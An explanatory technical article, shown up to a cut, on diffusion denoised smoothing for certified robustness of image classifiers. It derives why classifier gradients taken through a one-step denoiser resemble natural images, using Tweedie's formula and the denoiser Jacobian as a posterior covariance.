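# Gradients of an ordinary classifier taken through a one-step diffusion denoiser

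## The pipeline: add noise, denoise once, classify

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A denoised classifier first passes the picture through a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which removes noise in a single step. Computer scientists built this arrangement to get mathematical guarantees against tampering. They add random noise to the picture, denoise it once, and classify the result with an off-the-shelf classifier, meaning one trained on clean images and left unchanged. Researchers have reported that, as a side effect, the derivative of the class probability with respect to the noisy pixels tends to look like the picture, whereas the same derivative taken through the classifier alone looks like static.

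### Input gradients and the score

That derivative is the input gradient. For a picture x and a class c, it is ∇ₓ log p(c | x), which has one number for every colour value of every pixel. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of the class changes as that colour value increases. Pictures from ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually reach the classifier at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The input gradient then has 150,528 numbers and can be displayed as a picture of the same size.

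The gradient of an off-the-shelf classifier looks mostly like speckle when displayed as an image. A gradient is perceptually aligned if it shows features that people recognise, either of the image or of the class in question. Researchers first reported such gradients in adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on images with small worst-case perturbations.

The diffusion model also involves a different kind of gradient, the score. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ (the noise level) to all natural images gives noisy images with probability density p_σ. The score is ∇ₓ log p_σ(x), the direction in which probability density increases fastest from a noisy image x, and it doesn't depend on any class. Machine-learning papers also use "score" for a classifier's output, which is better called a class score.

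Tweedie's formula, an old result in statistics, ties the score to denoising:

D(x) = x + σ² ∇ₓ log p_σ(x)

Here D(x) is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, each weighted by its probability given x. It equals the noisy image plus the score multiplied by the noise variance. For example, suppose the clean brightness of a single pixel follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise also has standard deviation 0.1. Noisy values then have variance 0.02. At a noisy value of 0.7, the score is −0.2/0.02 = −10, and the formula gives 0.7 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.6, halfway back to the mean.

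Diffusion models approximate this average because they learn to predict the noise in a noisy image by minimizing squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average noise given that image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore write the output of a single denoising step as the expected clean image given the noisy one. If ε(x) is the predicted noise in units of σ, the denoised image is x − σε(x), and by Tweedie's formula the score is −ε(x)/σ. A trained diffusion model therefore provides an estimate of the score, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the network was trained.

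### A vote over noisy copies

The guarantees come from randomized smoothing. An attacker with access to a classifier can usually find a change to the picture that is too small to notice but flips the predicted class. Randomized smoothing replaces the single prediction with a vote. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a tiny perturbation can change the output for one picture arbitrarily, but hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies that determines the vote.

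Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the picture can move before the vote can change. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the worst case a single rival takes all the remaining votes, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 that is 0.64; with p_A = 0.99 it is 1.16. These are small distances. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each colour value by about a third of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Small as this is, undefended classifiers often have an accuracy near zero against attacks of that length.

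Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from the votes. In the standard version, which *RRISE* (2026) uses as a baseline, the estimate is a lower confidence bound, and the picture gets a certificate only if that bound exceeds one half. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen probability, commonly 99.9%, and the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. If 10,000 copies all vote alike, the bound on p_A is about 0.9993 and the radius cannot exceed roughly 3.2σ. Researchers report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

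The theorem holds for any classifier, but it guarantees little for one that fails on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The usual remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images, which brought a ResNet-50 to 52%. Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. This brought the off-the-shelf network to 33%, or 31% when they had no access to its internals. They called the method denoised smoothing. The vote is taken over f(D(x + δ)), where δ is the noise, D the denoiser and f the classifier, and the certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together.

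They had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. The denoisers did better when they were trained both to restore the picture and to preserve the label that the classifier gave to the clean picture.

### The algorithm

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed this last piece of custom training by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Kyungmin Lee had tried a similar idea in 2021 without much gain. Carlini and colleagues suggest this was probably because diffusion models were not yet good enough. Their own method, diffusion denoised smoothing, fits in under 15 lines of code. A single pass goes as follows.

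1. **Find the timestep.** A diffusion model learns to denoise at many strengths of noise, which it indexes by a timestep t. A constant α, close to 1 for weak noise and close to 0 for strong noise, belongs to each timestep. Pick the timestep for which σ² = (1 − α)/α.
2. **Add noise and rescale.** Draw Gaussian noise δ of standard deviation σ, add it to the picture x, and multiply the sum by √α.
3. **Denoise once.** Feed the result and the timestep to the diffusion model, and keep its estimate of the clean picture.
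4. **Classify.** Give that estimate to the off-the-shelf classifier and record the label.

An outer loop repeats the pass N times with fresh noise and counts the labels. A binomial test on the two most frequent labels then checks whether the lead could be due to chance. The procedure returns the leading label if the lead passes the test and abstains otherwise. A certificate needs many more passes than a prediction. To certify each picture, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and 10,000 on ImageNet.

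The rescaling in the second step is there because randomized smoothing and diffusion models add noise differently. Randomized smoothing leaves the picture at full strength and puts noise on top. A diffusion model trains on mixtures of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, in which the picture fades as the noise grows. Multiplying x + δ by √α gives the picture the right strength and leaves noise with variance ασ². For the mixture to match, ασ² must equal 1 − α, which is the condition in the first step. Solved for α, it reads

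α = 1/(1 + σ²).

A noise level of 0.25 thus gives α = 1/1.0625, or about 0.94. A level of 0.5 gives 0.80. A level of 1.0 gives 0.50, which means the picture and the noise have equal weight in the mixture.

These numbers are easy to misapply because they are for σ on the diffusion model's scale, where pixel values run from −1 to 1. Papers on certified robustness use a scale from 0 to 1, where the same noise has half the standard deviation.

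| σ with pixels from 0 to 1 | σ with pixels from −1 to 1 | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The results of Carlini and colleagues show that their noise levels are on the scale from 0 to 1, not the model's scale. At σ = 0.25 they certify 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.75, measured on the scale from 0 to 1. With 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, no radius can exceed about 3.8σ, even when the votes are unanimous. This limit is 0.95 if σ is on the same scale as the radius, but only 0.48 after conversion if σ is on the model's scale, which would make their result impossible. Their noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 therefore correspond to α of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 in the diffusion model, much noisier than the values the formula gives without the scale conversion.

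### Certified accuracy in 2022 and since

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT large, a 305-million-parameter classifier that classifies 88.6% of unmodified images correctly. The diffusion model was class-unconditional, meaning that it receives no label. For CIFAR-10, they used a smaller diffusion model and a vision transformer (ViT) with 97.9% accuracy.

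On ImageNet, the pipeline reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, with 82.8% accuracy on clean images. The best earlier method certified 57% at that radius, and Lee's certified 41%. On CIFAR-10, the pipeline certified 63.0% at radius 0.5 with no retraining. Part of that accuracy came from using a ViT classifier pretrained on a much larger set of images. A Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 certified 55.7% with the same denoiser. The pipeline's advantage also shrank as the radius grew, and at radius 3 on ImageNet it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble trained for robustness.

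Other groups have since rerun the method and got slightly lower figures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, where the original figure for that noise level was 67.8%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 it reports 57.0%, compared with 63.0% originally, but it used a tenth as many noisy copies, which by itself reduces the certified radii. The paper also adds a second network that chooses a noise level for each picture, because accuracy at small radii is better with weak noise, while large radii require strong noise.

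Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest recent ImageNet figure at radius 0.5, 74%, after fine-tuning the classifier on difficult denoised images. They tested on only 100 images, so the standard error is more than four percentage points and the lead over the 71.1% reported in 2022 means little. Comparing results within their own experiments is more informative, since the unmodified pipeline certified 62% with the same classifier, which is smaller than the 2022 one.

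*DensePure* (2022) has the strongest figures at larger radii. It runs the whole denoising process several times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, still list it first on ImageNet at radius 1.0, with 67.0%. Their own method fits a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of a pretrained network and computes the radius from that, without a denoiser or a vote. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 78.2% at radius 0.5, far above the diffusion pipeline. However, the computation needs a limit on how fast the features can change with the pixels. They estimate this limit, whereas a strict proof would need an upper bound, so the 78.2% is hard to compare with a figure from randomized smoothing.

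In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, so a single pass gives a strict, deterministic certificate without a vote. Their best model has two billion parameters and certifies 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Basis of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
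| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | vote, one denoising step |
| *DensePure* | – | 67.0 | 42.2 | vote, repeated full denoising |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | vote, one step, fine-tuned classifier |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | vote, noise level chosen per picture |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues | – | 45.7 | 31.1 | Gaussian class model, estimated constant |
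| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4 | – | deterministic bound |

The groups used different classifiers and different samples of test images, so gaps of a few points in this table are not meaningful. Four years later, diffusion models placed in front of ordinary classifiers are still at or near the top.

### Why one step

To generate a picture, a diffusion model predicts the clean picture, mixes that prediction with the current noisy picture and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy picture, and repeats this hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues used only one step, which may seem odd because the full process produces much sharper pictures.

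Their reason is that the full chain invents detail. At the first step, the model already has all the information about the original that the noisy picture contains. Each later step adds noise, so it can only lose some of that information. The chain produces a sharper picture by filling in detail from what the model has learned about pictures in general. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one step gives a blurred but mostly faithful version of the original, while the full chain gives a photorealistic picture that may show something else. The classifier then labels whatever that picture shows, so the chain in effect does part of the classification before the classifier runs. Tweedie's formula explains the blur. One step returns an average over all the clean pictures consistent with the noisy one, and the average is smooth where those pictures disagree.

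Training at other noise levels seems to help a diffusion model at the level being tested, which would explain why it beats the plain one-step denoisers of Salman and colleagues at the same job. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured the ViT's accuracy on the denoised pictures. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one also trained at 0.25 and 1.0, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range that diffusion models normally use.

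In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues found an exception to the case against many steps. A deterministic sampler published by Karras and colleagues in 2022, which takes 18 steps without injecting fresh noise, beat one step in every comparison. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on denoised pictures rose from 50.8% to 54.0% for the ViT and from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet. These are plain accuracies, not certified ones, but they suggest that the fresh randomness lowers accuracy more than the number of steps does. The much larger gain for the Wide-ResNet may mean that a classifier with narrower training suffers more from the blur in the one-step denoiser's averaged output. *DensePure* keeps the randomness but reduces its effect by taking a majority vote over repeated runs.

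One-step denoising still takes far less compute than the deterministic sampler, which needs 35 evaluations of the diffusion model for each picture. It is also the simplest version to differentiate, because it is a single pass through one network. Tweedie's formula gives that network's ideal output exactly.

The certificate limits how quickly the share of votes for a class can change as the picture changes (Φ⁻¹ of that share cannot change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance), but it doesn't identify which pixels matter. The through-denoiser gradient is the derivative of the class log-probability for a single noisy copy, taken back through the classifier and the denoiser to the noisy pixels. It equals the classifier's input gradient at the denoised picture, multiplied by the transpose of the denoiser Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the denoised picture with respect to the noisy one.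 No theorem about votes determines what this gradient looks like, which leaves open what the gradients of this pipeline are like and why.

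## What the denoiser does to the classifier's gradient

By the chain rule, the through-denoiser gradient at a noisy picture x is

∇ₓ log p(c | D(x)) = Jᵀg

Here J is the denoiser Jacobian and g is the off-the-shelf classifier's input gradient at the denoised picture D(x). The formula holds for any differentiable function of the denoised picture. For example, *Backward-Consistent Diffusion Sampling for Sparsely Observed PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) uses it with a general loss in place of the class log-probability. For an ImageNet picture, J has about 22.7 billion entries, but backpropagation computes the product Jᵀg without constructing J.

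*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) mainly proposes using images with noise added and then removed as extra training data, but it also applies the formula to denoised classifiers and examines the gradients that come back through the denoiser. It reports that the recognisable structure in these gradients comes from the multiplication by J.

### The denoiser Jacobian as a covariance

Tweedie's formula, D(x) = x + σ² ∇ₓ log p_σ(x), gives a first answer. Differentiating both sides gives

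J = I + σ² ∇ₓ² log p_σ(x),

where I is the identity matrix and the last factor is the score derivative, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density of noisy images. Such a matrix is symmetric, so for an ideal denoiser J and Jᵀ are the same (a trained network's Jacobian is only approximately symmetric).

Because J is symmetric, the through-denoiser gradient is Jg, where g is the classifier's gradient. Adding a small amount of g to the noisy picture changes the denoised picture by Jg per unit added. So the through-denoiser gradient is what remains of g after denoising. If g is mostly speckle, a good denoiser removes most of it.

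A second expression for J shows what is left. Let u be a clean picture that could have produced x. By Bayes' rule, its probability given x is

p(u | x) ∝ p(u) exp(−|x − u|² / 2σ²) / p_σ(x)

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to x. The term for p(u) drops out because it doesn't depend on x, which leaves

∇ₓ log p(u | x) = (u − x)/σ² − ∇ₓ log p_σ(x) = (u − D(x))/σ²

The second equality is Tweedie's formula again, with the score written as (D(x) − x)/σ². When x moves slightly, candidates further than average in the direction of movement become more probable, and the others become less so.

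The denoised picture is the average of the candidates, D(x) = ∫ u p(u | x) du. Its derivative is

J = ∫ u ∇ₓp(u | x)ᵀ du = (1/σ²) E[u (u − D(x))ᵀ | x] = (1/σ²) Cov[u | x]

In the last step, replacing the first u by u − D(x) changes nothing because u − D(x) averages to zero. The result, Theorem 4.1 of Sastry and colleagues, is that J equals the posterior covariance divided by the noise variance when the denoiser is ideal. The posterior covariance is a matrix that records how much each colour value varies across the candidates and how each pair of values varies together. The proof assumes Gaussian noise but nothing about how natural pictures are distributed.

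J multiplies g's component along each eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so J can shrink or stretch these components but cannot reverse them. To first order, moving the denoised picture a short way along Jg therefore never lowers the class log-probability.

The average eigenvalue of J is the expected squared error of the denoised picture per colour value, divided by σ², because the diagonal of the posterior covariance adds up to the total expected squared error. A denoiser that works well must therefore suppress most directions. For example, if it leaves 5% of the noise's squared error, the eigenvalues average 0.05 and at most a tenth of them can exceed 0.5.

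### Why the diffusion model's scaling cancels

A diffusion model receives the rescaled picture y = √α · x, so an extra factor might seem to enter the gradient. The rescaled picture consists of √α · u plus noise of variance 1 − α. For this case Tweedie's formula becomes, in the version that Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, use with other symbols,

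E[u | y] = (y + (1 − α) ∇ log q(y)) / √α,

where q is the density of rescaled noisy pictures. Repeating the proof with y in place of x gives a derivative of √α/(1 − α) times the posterior covariance. But x reaches the model through y = √α · x, and this contributes another factor of √α. The product is α/(1 − α) times the posterior covariance. Since σ² = (1 − α)/α, that is the posterior covariance divided by σ², as before.

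*DiffAug* keeps the denoised picture at the faded strength √α · u and differentiates with respect to y. The second factor of √α then comes from the output instead of the input, and the matrix is the same. Changing the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] also makes no difference, as long as σ is rescaled to match. But differentiating with respect to y while giving the classifier a full-strength picture makes the gradient larger by a factor of 1/√α, or 1.41 at α = 0.5, without changing its pattern.

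### The score and its derivative

The score determines the denoised picture, where the classifier's gradient is taken, but it is not itself a term in the resulting gradient. The score's derivative determines how strongly each direction in the classifier's gradient passes through the denoiser.

The two are easy to confuse because the score is a term in a related formula. Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model towards pictures of a chosen class, and Bayes' rule gives the direction as a sum:

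∇ₓ log p_σ(x | c) = ∇ₓ log p_σ(x) + ∇ₓ log p_σ(c | x)

The first term on the right is the score. The through-denoiser gradient replaces only the second term, so its resemblance to the picture does not come from adding the score.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose the data have two coordinates, both normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The first coordinate represents a way in which natural pictures differ a lot, and the second a way in which they hardly differ. With σ = 0.5 the noise variance is 0.25, and the noisy data have variances 1.25 and 0.26. The score at a point (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁/1.25, −x₂/0.26), and its derivative has the entries −0.80 and −3.85 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of J are then

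1 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.80 and 1 − 0.25 × 3.85 = 0.038

The covariance formula gives the same numbers. The posterior variances are 0.20 and 0.0096, and dividing them by 0.25 gives 0.80 and 0.038.

Suppose the classifier's gradient g is (1, 10), almost entirely in the direction in which the data hardly vary. Multiplying by J turns it into (0.80, 0.38), which reduces its angle to the first axis from 84 degrees to 26 and its length from 10 to 0.9. If someone uses this gradient to change the noisy input, the denoiser filters the change again, so the denoised point moves in proportion to JJᵀg, which here is (0.64, 0.015).

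At the data mean, the score is zero and the denoiser does not move the point, but J still maps (1, 10) to (0.80, 0.38). At (2, 0.3), the score is (−1.60, −1.15) and the denoiser moves the point to (1.6, 0.012), but J is the same. If the classifier has the same gradient everywhere, the through-denoiser gradient is therefore identical at the two points, even though the scores differ.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, derive the general formula for Gaussian data on a flat subspace. In a direction where the data have variance v, it gives J the eigenvalue v/(v + σ²). The effect on the gradient therefore depends heavily on the noise level:

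| σ | Eigenvalue for data variance 1 | Eigenvalue for data variance 0.01 | (1, 10) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | (1.00, 8.0) |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | (0.99, 5.0) |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.038 | (0.80, 0.38) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | (0.50, 0.099) |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | (0.20, 0.025) |

Very weak noise leaves the gradient nearly unchanged. Very strong noise shrinks both components, and the ratio between the eigenvalues levels off at 100, the ratio of the data variances. When σ² is well above the smaller variance and below the larger one, J removes most of the low-variance component and keeps most of the high-variance one. Real images have many different variances, so raising σ gradually suppresses more directions.

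### Why the surviving directions are plausible changes

For real pictures, the covariance formula can be written out as

Jg = (1/σ²) E[(u − D(x)) w(u) | x], with w(u) = gᵀ(u − D(x))

The denoised picture is the average of the candidate clean pictures, which are natural pictures. To get the through-denoiser gradient, each candidate's difference from this average is multiplied by a weight w(u), and the results are averaged. The weight is how much the class log-probability would rise from the denoised picture to the candidate u if it changed at the constant rate g.

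Such differences tend to have structure. If x is a noisy photograph of a dog, the candidates may differ in where the edge of an ear runs or how dark the coat is, but they don't differ by independent speckle at every pixel, because natural pictures don't contain it. A speckled g therefore affects only the weights on the difference pictures, which supply the visible pattern. Sastry and colleagues make the same argument using the principal directions of the posterior covariance, and support it with pictures of J's components for small CIFAR-10 images.

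The gradient may not highlight the object. The difference pictures come entirely from the diffusion model, which is not given a class label in the standard pipeline. If the candidates differ mainly in the background and g favours some backgrounds over others, the gradient will highlight the background.

The candidates also become more varied as the noise grows. With weak noise, they all look much like the original. At high noise, Sastry and colleagues found that some denoised versions of a dog resembled buildings. When the noise is very strong, x carries almost no information about the original, so the candidates are all natural pictures. J then approaches the covariance of the whole dataset divided by σ², which is the same for every input. The gradient can still have smooth, large-scale structure, but J no longer makes that structure specific to the picture.

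The eigenvalues stay below 1 for Gaussian data but can exceed 1 for other data. Suppose the clean pictures form two separate groups, 4σ apart, and x lies midway between them. The candidates lie about 2σ on either side of the average, so the posterior variance along the line between the groups is about 4σ² and the eigenvalue is about 4. Moving x slightly toward one group makes that group much more likely, and the denoised picture moves about four times as far as x. The score derivative is positive here because the log-density of noisy pictures has a valley between the groups. Near such a valley, the difference between the groups can dominate the gradient.

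This amplification is limited because the average of J over all noisy pictures has no eigenvalue above 1. The average of the score derivative is −E[ssᵀ], where s is the score, so the average of J is I − σ²E[ssᵀ]. If J amplifies a direction at some pictures, it must shrink the same direction at others.

### One noisy copy or an average over many

So far x has been a single noisy copy, x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the clean picture and δ is one draw of noise. With δ fixed, the gradient with respect to x₀ equals the gradient with respect to x. A new draw of δ gives a different gradient, because it changes both the denoised picture the classifier receives and J, which depends on x.

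Averaging the gradients over many draws removes much of this variation. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, and what remains is

E_δ[∇ log p(c | D(x₀ + δ))] = ∇ E_δ[log p(c | D(x₀ + δ))],

with both gradients taken with respect to x₀. The average is therefore the exact gradient of a different function, the expected log-probability of the class over noisy copies. In general it isn't the average J multiplied by the average g, because the two vary together from draw to draw.

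Taking the logarithm after averaging gives yet another gradient:

∇ log E_δ[p(c | D(x₀ + δ))] = E_δ[p(c | D(x₀ + δ)) ∇ log p(c | D(x₀ + δ))] / E_δ[p(c | D(x₀ + δ))]

This version weights each noisy copy by the class probability. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.1 for another, the first counts nine times as much. In the plain average the two count equally, so copies in which the classifier barely recognizes the object can have a large influence on the result.

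The certified classifier in randomized smoothing counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, so its gradient differs from that of the averaged probabilities. The label of a single noisy copy has zero derivative almost everywhere, because an infinitesimal change to the pixels almost never changes the label. But the share of votes for class c changes smoothly with x₀, and its gradient is E_δ[δ · 1(label = c)]/σ², where 1(label = c) is 1 if the copy gets the label c and 0 otherwise. This gradient can be estimated without backpropagation. A gradient taken through the denoiser for one noisy copy measures how the pipeline's output responds to changes in that copy, and it can differ considerably from the gradient of the vote share used for the certificate.

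### Projection onto the data manifold

Before *DiffAug*, researchers in image reconstruction had studied gradients taken through a one-step denoiser and explained them geometrically. A common idealisation places natural images on a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The tangent space at each point contains the directions that stay on the surface for a short distance. On this view, the denoiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface.

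Chung and colleagues wanted to recover pictures from incomplete measurements, such as a photograph with a hole in it. At each step of the diffusion process they corrected the picture with the gradient, taken through the denoiser, of the squared error between the measurements and what the denoised picture would have produced. They proved that this gradient lies in the tangent space. The proof makes three assumptions:

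- Around each picture, the data manifold is exactly flat and has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space.
- The data are spread uniformly over the manifold.
- The diffusion model has learned the score perfectly.

Under these assumptions the candidates for x are spread symmetrically around the point of the manifold nearest to x, so the denoiser returns that point. Moving x along the manifold moves the denoised picture by the same amount, while moving x at right angles to the manifold leaves the denoised picture unchanged. J is therefore an orthogonal projection onto the tangent space, with eigenvalues of 1 along the manifold and 0 across it. The covariance formula gives the same eigenvalues, because the posterior variance is σ² in every direction along a uniform flat surface and zero across it. Strictly, the symmetry requires the flat region to extend well beyond the range of the candidates,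 since near an edge more of them would lie on one side.

The theorem is about measurement error, but the projection applies to any gradient at the denoised image, including a classifier's. In this flat model, the score is (D(x) − x)/σ² and points straight at the manifold. The gradient through the denoiser lies along the manifold, so it is perpendicular to the score.

In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of uniform data but require the data to lie on a single linear subspace. They prove that the gradient taken through an exact denoiser then lies in the subspace, for any distribution with a density on it. Their proof decomposes the score, but the result also follows directly from the covariance formula, because Jg is a weighted sum of differences between candidates that all lie in the subspace. This is weaker than showing that J is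 a projection, because J can still stretch or shrink directions within the subspace. Guo and colleagues also write that the earlier work claimed to preserve the manifold without a formal proof, but Chung and colleagues do give one in their appendix, under the stricter assumptions above.

The same paper shows that if the objective's gradient points out of the subspace, adding it directly to the sampling process, without J, pushes the generated samples out too. Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient by steering a trained diffusion model in a simulation with 16-dimensional data in a 64-dimensional space. The samples stayed much closer to the subspace when the gradient passed through the denoiser. The denoiser was a neural network with 14.8 million parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on having an exact score function.

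Natural pictures don't form a linear subspace, though. If they did, the average of two photographs would look natural, but it is usually a double exposure. Curved manifolds need separate theorems, which give only approximate results. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, for data spread over a smooth curved manifold, I + σ² times the score derivative approaches the projection onto the tangent space as σ goes to zero. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes how quickly this happens. For pictures at full strength, the posterior covariance is of order σ² along the manifold and smaller by a factor of order (σ/τ)² across it, where τ is a length that depends on the manifold's shape. J is then of order 1 along the manifold and at most of order (σ/τ)² across it.

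*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the same separation in the score derivative, whose eigenvalues are small along the manifold and large in magnitude across it. Since J = I + σ² times the score derivative, J leaves gradient components nearly unchanged where the eigenvalue is near zero and nearly removes them where it is near −1/σ².

Zhang and colleagues show that even for Gaussian data on a flat subspace, the denoiser becomes a projection only as the noise goes to zero. At any positive noise level, it also shrinks the picture towards the mean. Some descriptions of this result are therefore too strong, including the review *Denoising* (2024), which calls denoising at small noise "precisely a projection" onto the local tangent.

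The noise levels used for certification are far from that limit. The theorems for curved manifolds apply close to the surface, where each noisy picture has a unique nearest point. The largest distance within which this holds is the manifold's reach, and *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) equates denoising with projection only when the noise is small compared with the reach. Chung and colleagues calculate that noisy pictures lie about σ√(n − l) from a flat manifold of dimension l, where n is the number of colour values. For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, with pixels from 0 to 1 and l much smaller than n, that distance is about 194. An all-black and an all-white picture are only 388 apart, so the noisy picture is probably well outside the region the theorems cover.

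J may still act much like a projection at these noise levels. Most of the noise points in directions in which natural pictures hardly differ, and such noise lowers the probability of all the candidates about equally, so it doesn't make them more varied. The covariance formula holds at every noise level and needs no manifold, so it is a firmer basis here than the projection theorems for explaining the gradient of an ideal denoiser.

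## Whether the gradients look like the image

The covariance formula predicts that an ideal denoiser gives the classifier's gradient the structure of natural pictures. It doesn't predict whether people would recognise the image in a real pipeline's gradient. The direct evidence is a handful of pictures that Sastry and colleagues published.

### The published pictures

Sastry and colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs up to timestep 300 of 999, denoised them once, classified the results with a vision transformer (ViT), and took the gradient of the class log-probability with respect to the noisy pixels. With the linear noise schedule usual for such ImageNet models, timestep 300 corresponds to an α of about 0.40, or a σ of about 0.62 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. This σ lies between the two strongest noise levels Carlini and colleagues used for certification.

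The paper's main figure shows a photograph next to its gradient. The paper reports the same perceptual alignment others had found in noise-trained and adversarially trained classifiers, and describes itself as the first to analyse what gradients taken through a denoiser look like.

A gradient has positive and negative values of any size, so it needs rescaling before it can be displayed as an image. Sastry and colleagues used min-max normalisation, which maps the smallest value to the darkest shade and the largest to the brightest, and then maximised the contrast. Rescaling preserves shapes, but it makes a faint pattern look as prominent as a strong one and hides the gradient's length. A gradient that J has shrunk to a hundredth of its length looks the same as one that J left unchanged. The figure also omits g, the gradient at the denoised picture before multiplication by J, so readers cannot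 see how much J changed it.

Sastry and colleagues had fine-tuned the ViT in the figure for 20 epochs on ordinary and denoised pictures, the training method their paper proposes. A classifier trained on denoised pictures at every noise level may have a smoother g to begin with. If J supplies the structure, a ViT trained only on clean images should give similar gradients. They used such a ViT as the baseline in their accuracy tests, but the figure doesn't include its gradients.

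Their most direct evidence that the structure comes from J is in an appendix and concerns another classifier. This one guides image generation and takes two inputs, the noisy picture x and the denoised picture D(x). Its gradient therefore has two parts:

d log p / dx = ∂ log p / ∂x + Jᵀ (∂ log p / ∂D(x))

The figure shows the total gradient, its first term, the derivative with respect to D(x), and the product of that derivative with J. The last two show the derivative before and after multiplication by J, a comparison the ViT figure lacks. But this classifier, too, was trained on denoised images, along with noisy ones. Sastry and colleagues do not measure the resemblance in either figure or ask viewers to rate it.

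Another appendix leaves out the classifier. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, few enough to compute J in full. Sastry and colleagues did this for several pictures and applied a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a stretching factor. For an ideal denoiser, the input and output directions coincide and the factors are the eigenvalues of J. A trained network only approximates this. Sastry and colleagues show both sets of directions and find the principal ones perceptually aligned, but they don't give the noise level. The level matters because weak noise leaves J close to the identity matrix, and then no direction stands out.

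The decomposition supports the covariance explanation, but it also makes the gradient pictures weaker evidence about the classifier. If J mainly passes directions that look like parts of the image, almost any vector multiplied by J will look somewhat like the image, whether or not it came from the classifier.

### Measuring the resemblance

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" for several different findings. Some mean that the gradient highlights relevant features, and others mean that repeatedly following it produces a picture of the class. Most of the earlier evidence came from looking at pictures, so they proposed a way to measure the alignment.

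Ideally, they would compare a classifier's gradient with that of the best possible classifier. Nobody has that classifier, so they use the score as a stand-in, on the grounds that both gradients lie along the same data manifold. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient of each of the ten class scores, taken before the classifier converts them to probabilities, and add the ten gradients together.
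2. Estimate the score with a diffusion model as (D(x) − x)/σ², with σ = 0.5.
3. Compare the two as images using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance based on how differently an older image classifier, AlexNet, responds to them. Report 1 − LPIPS, so that higher values mean greater similarity.

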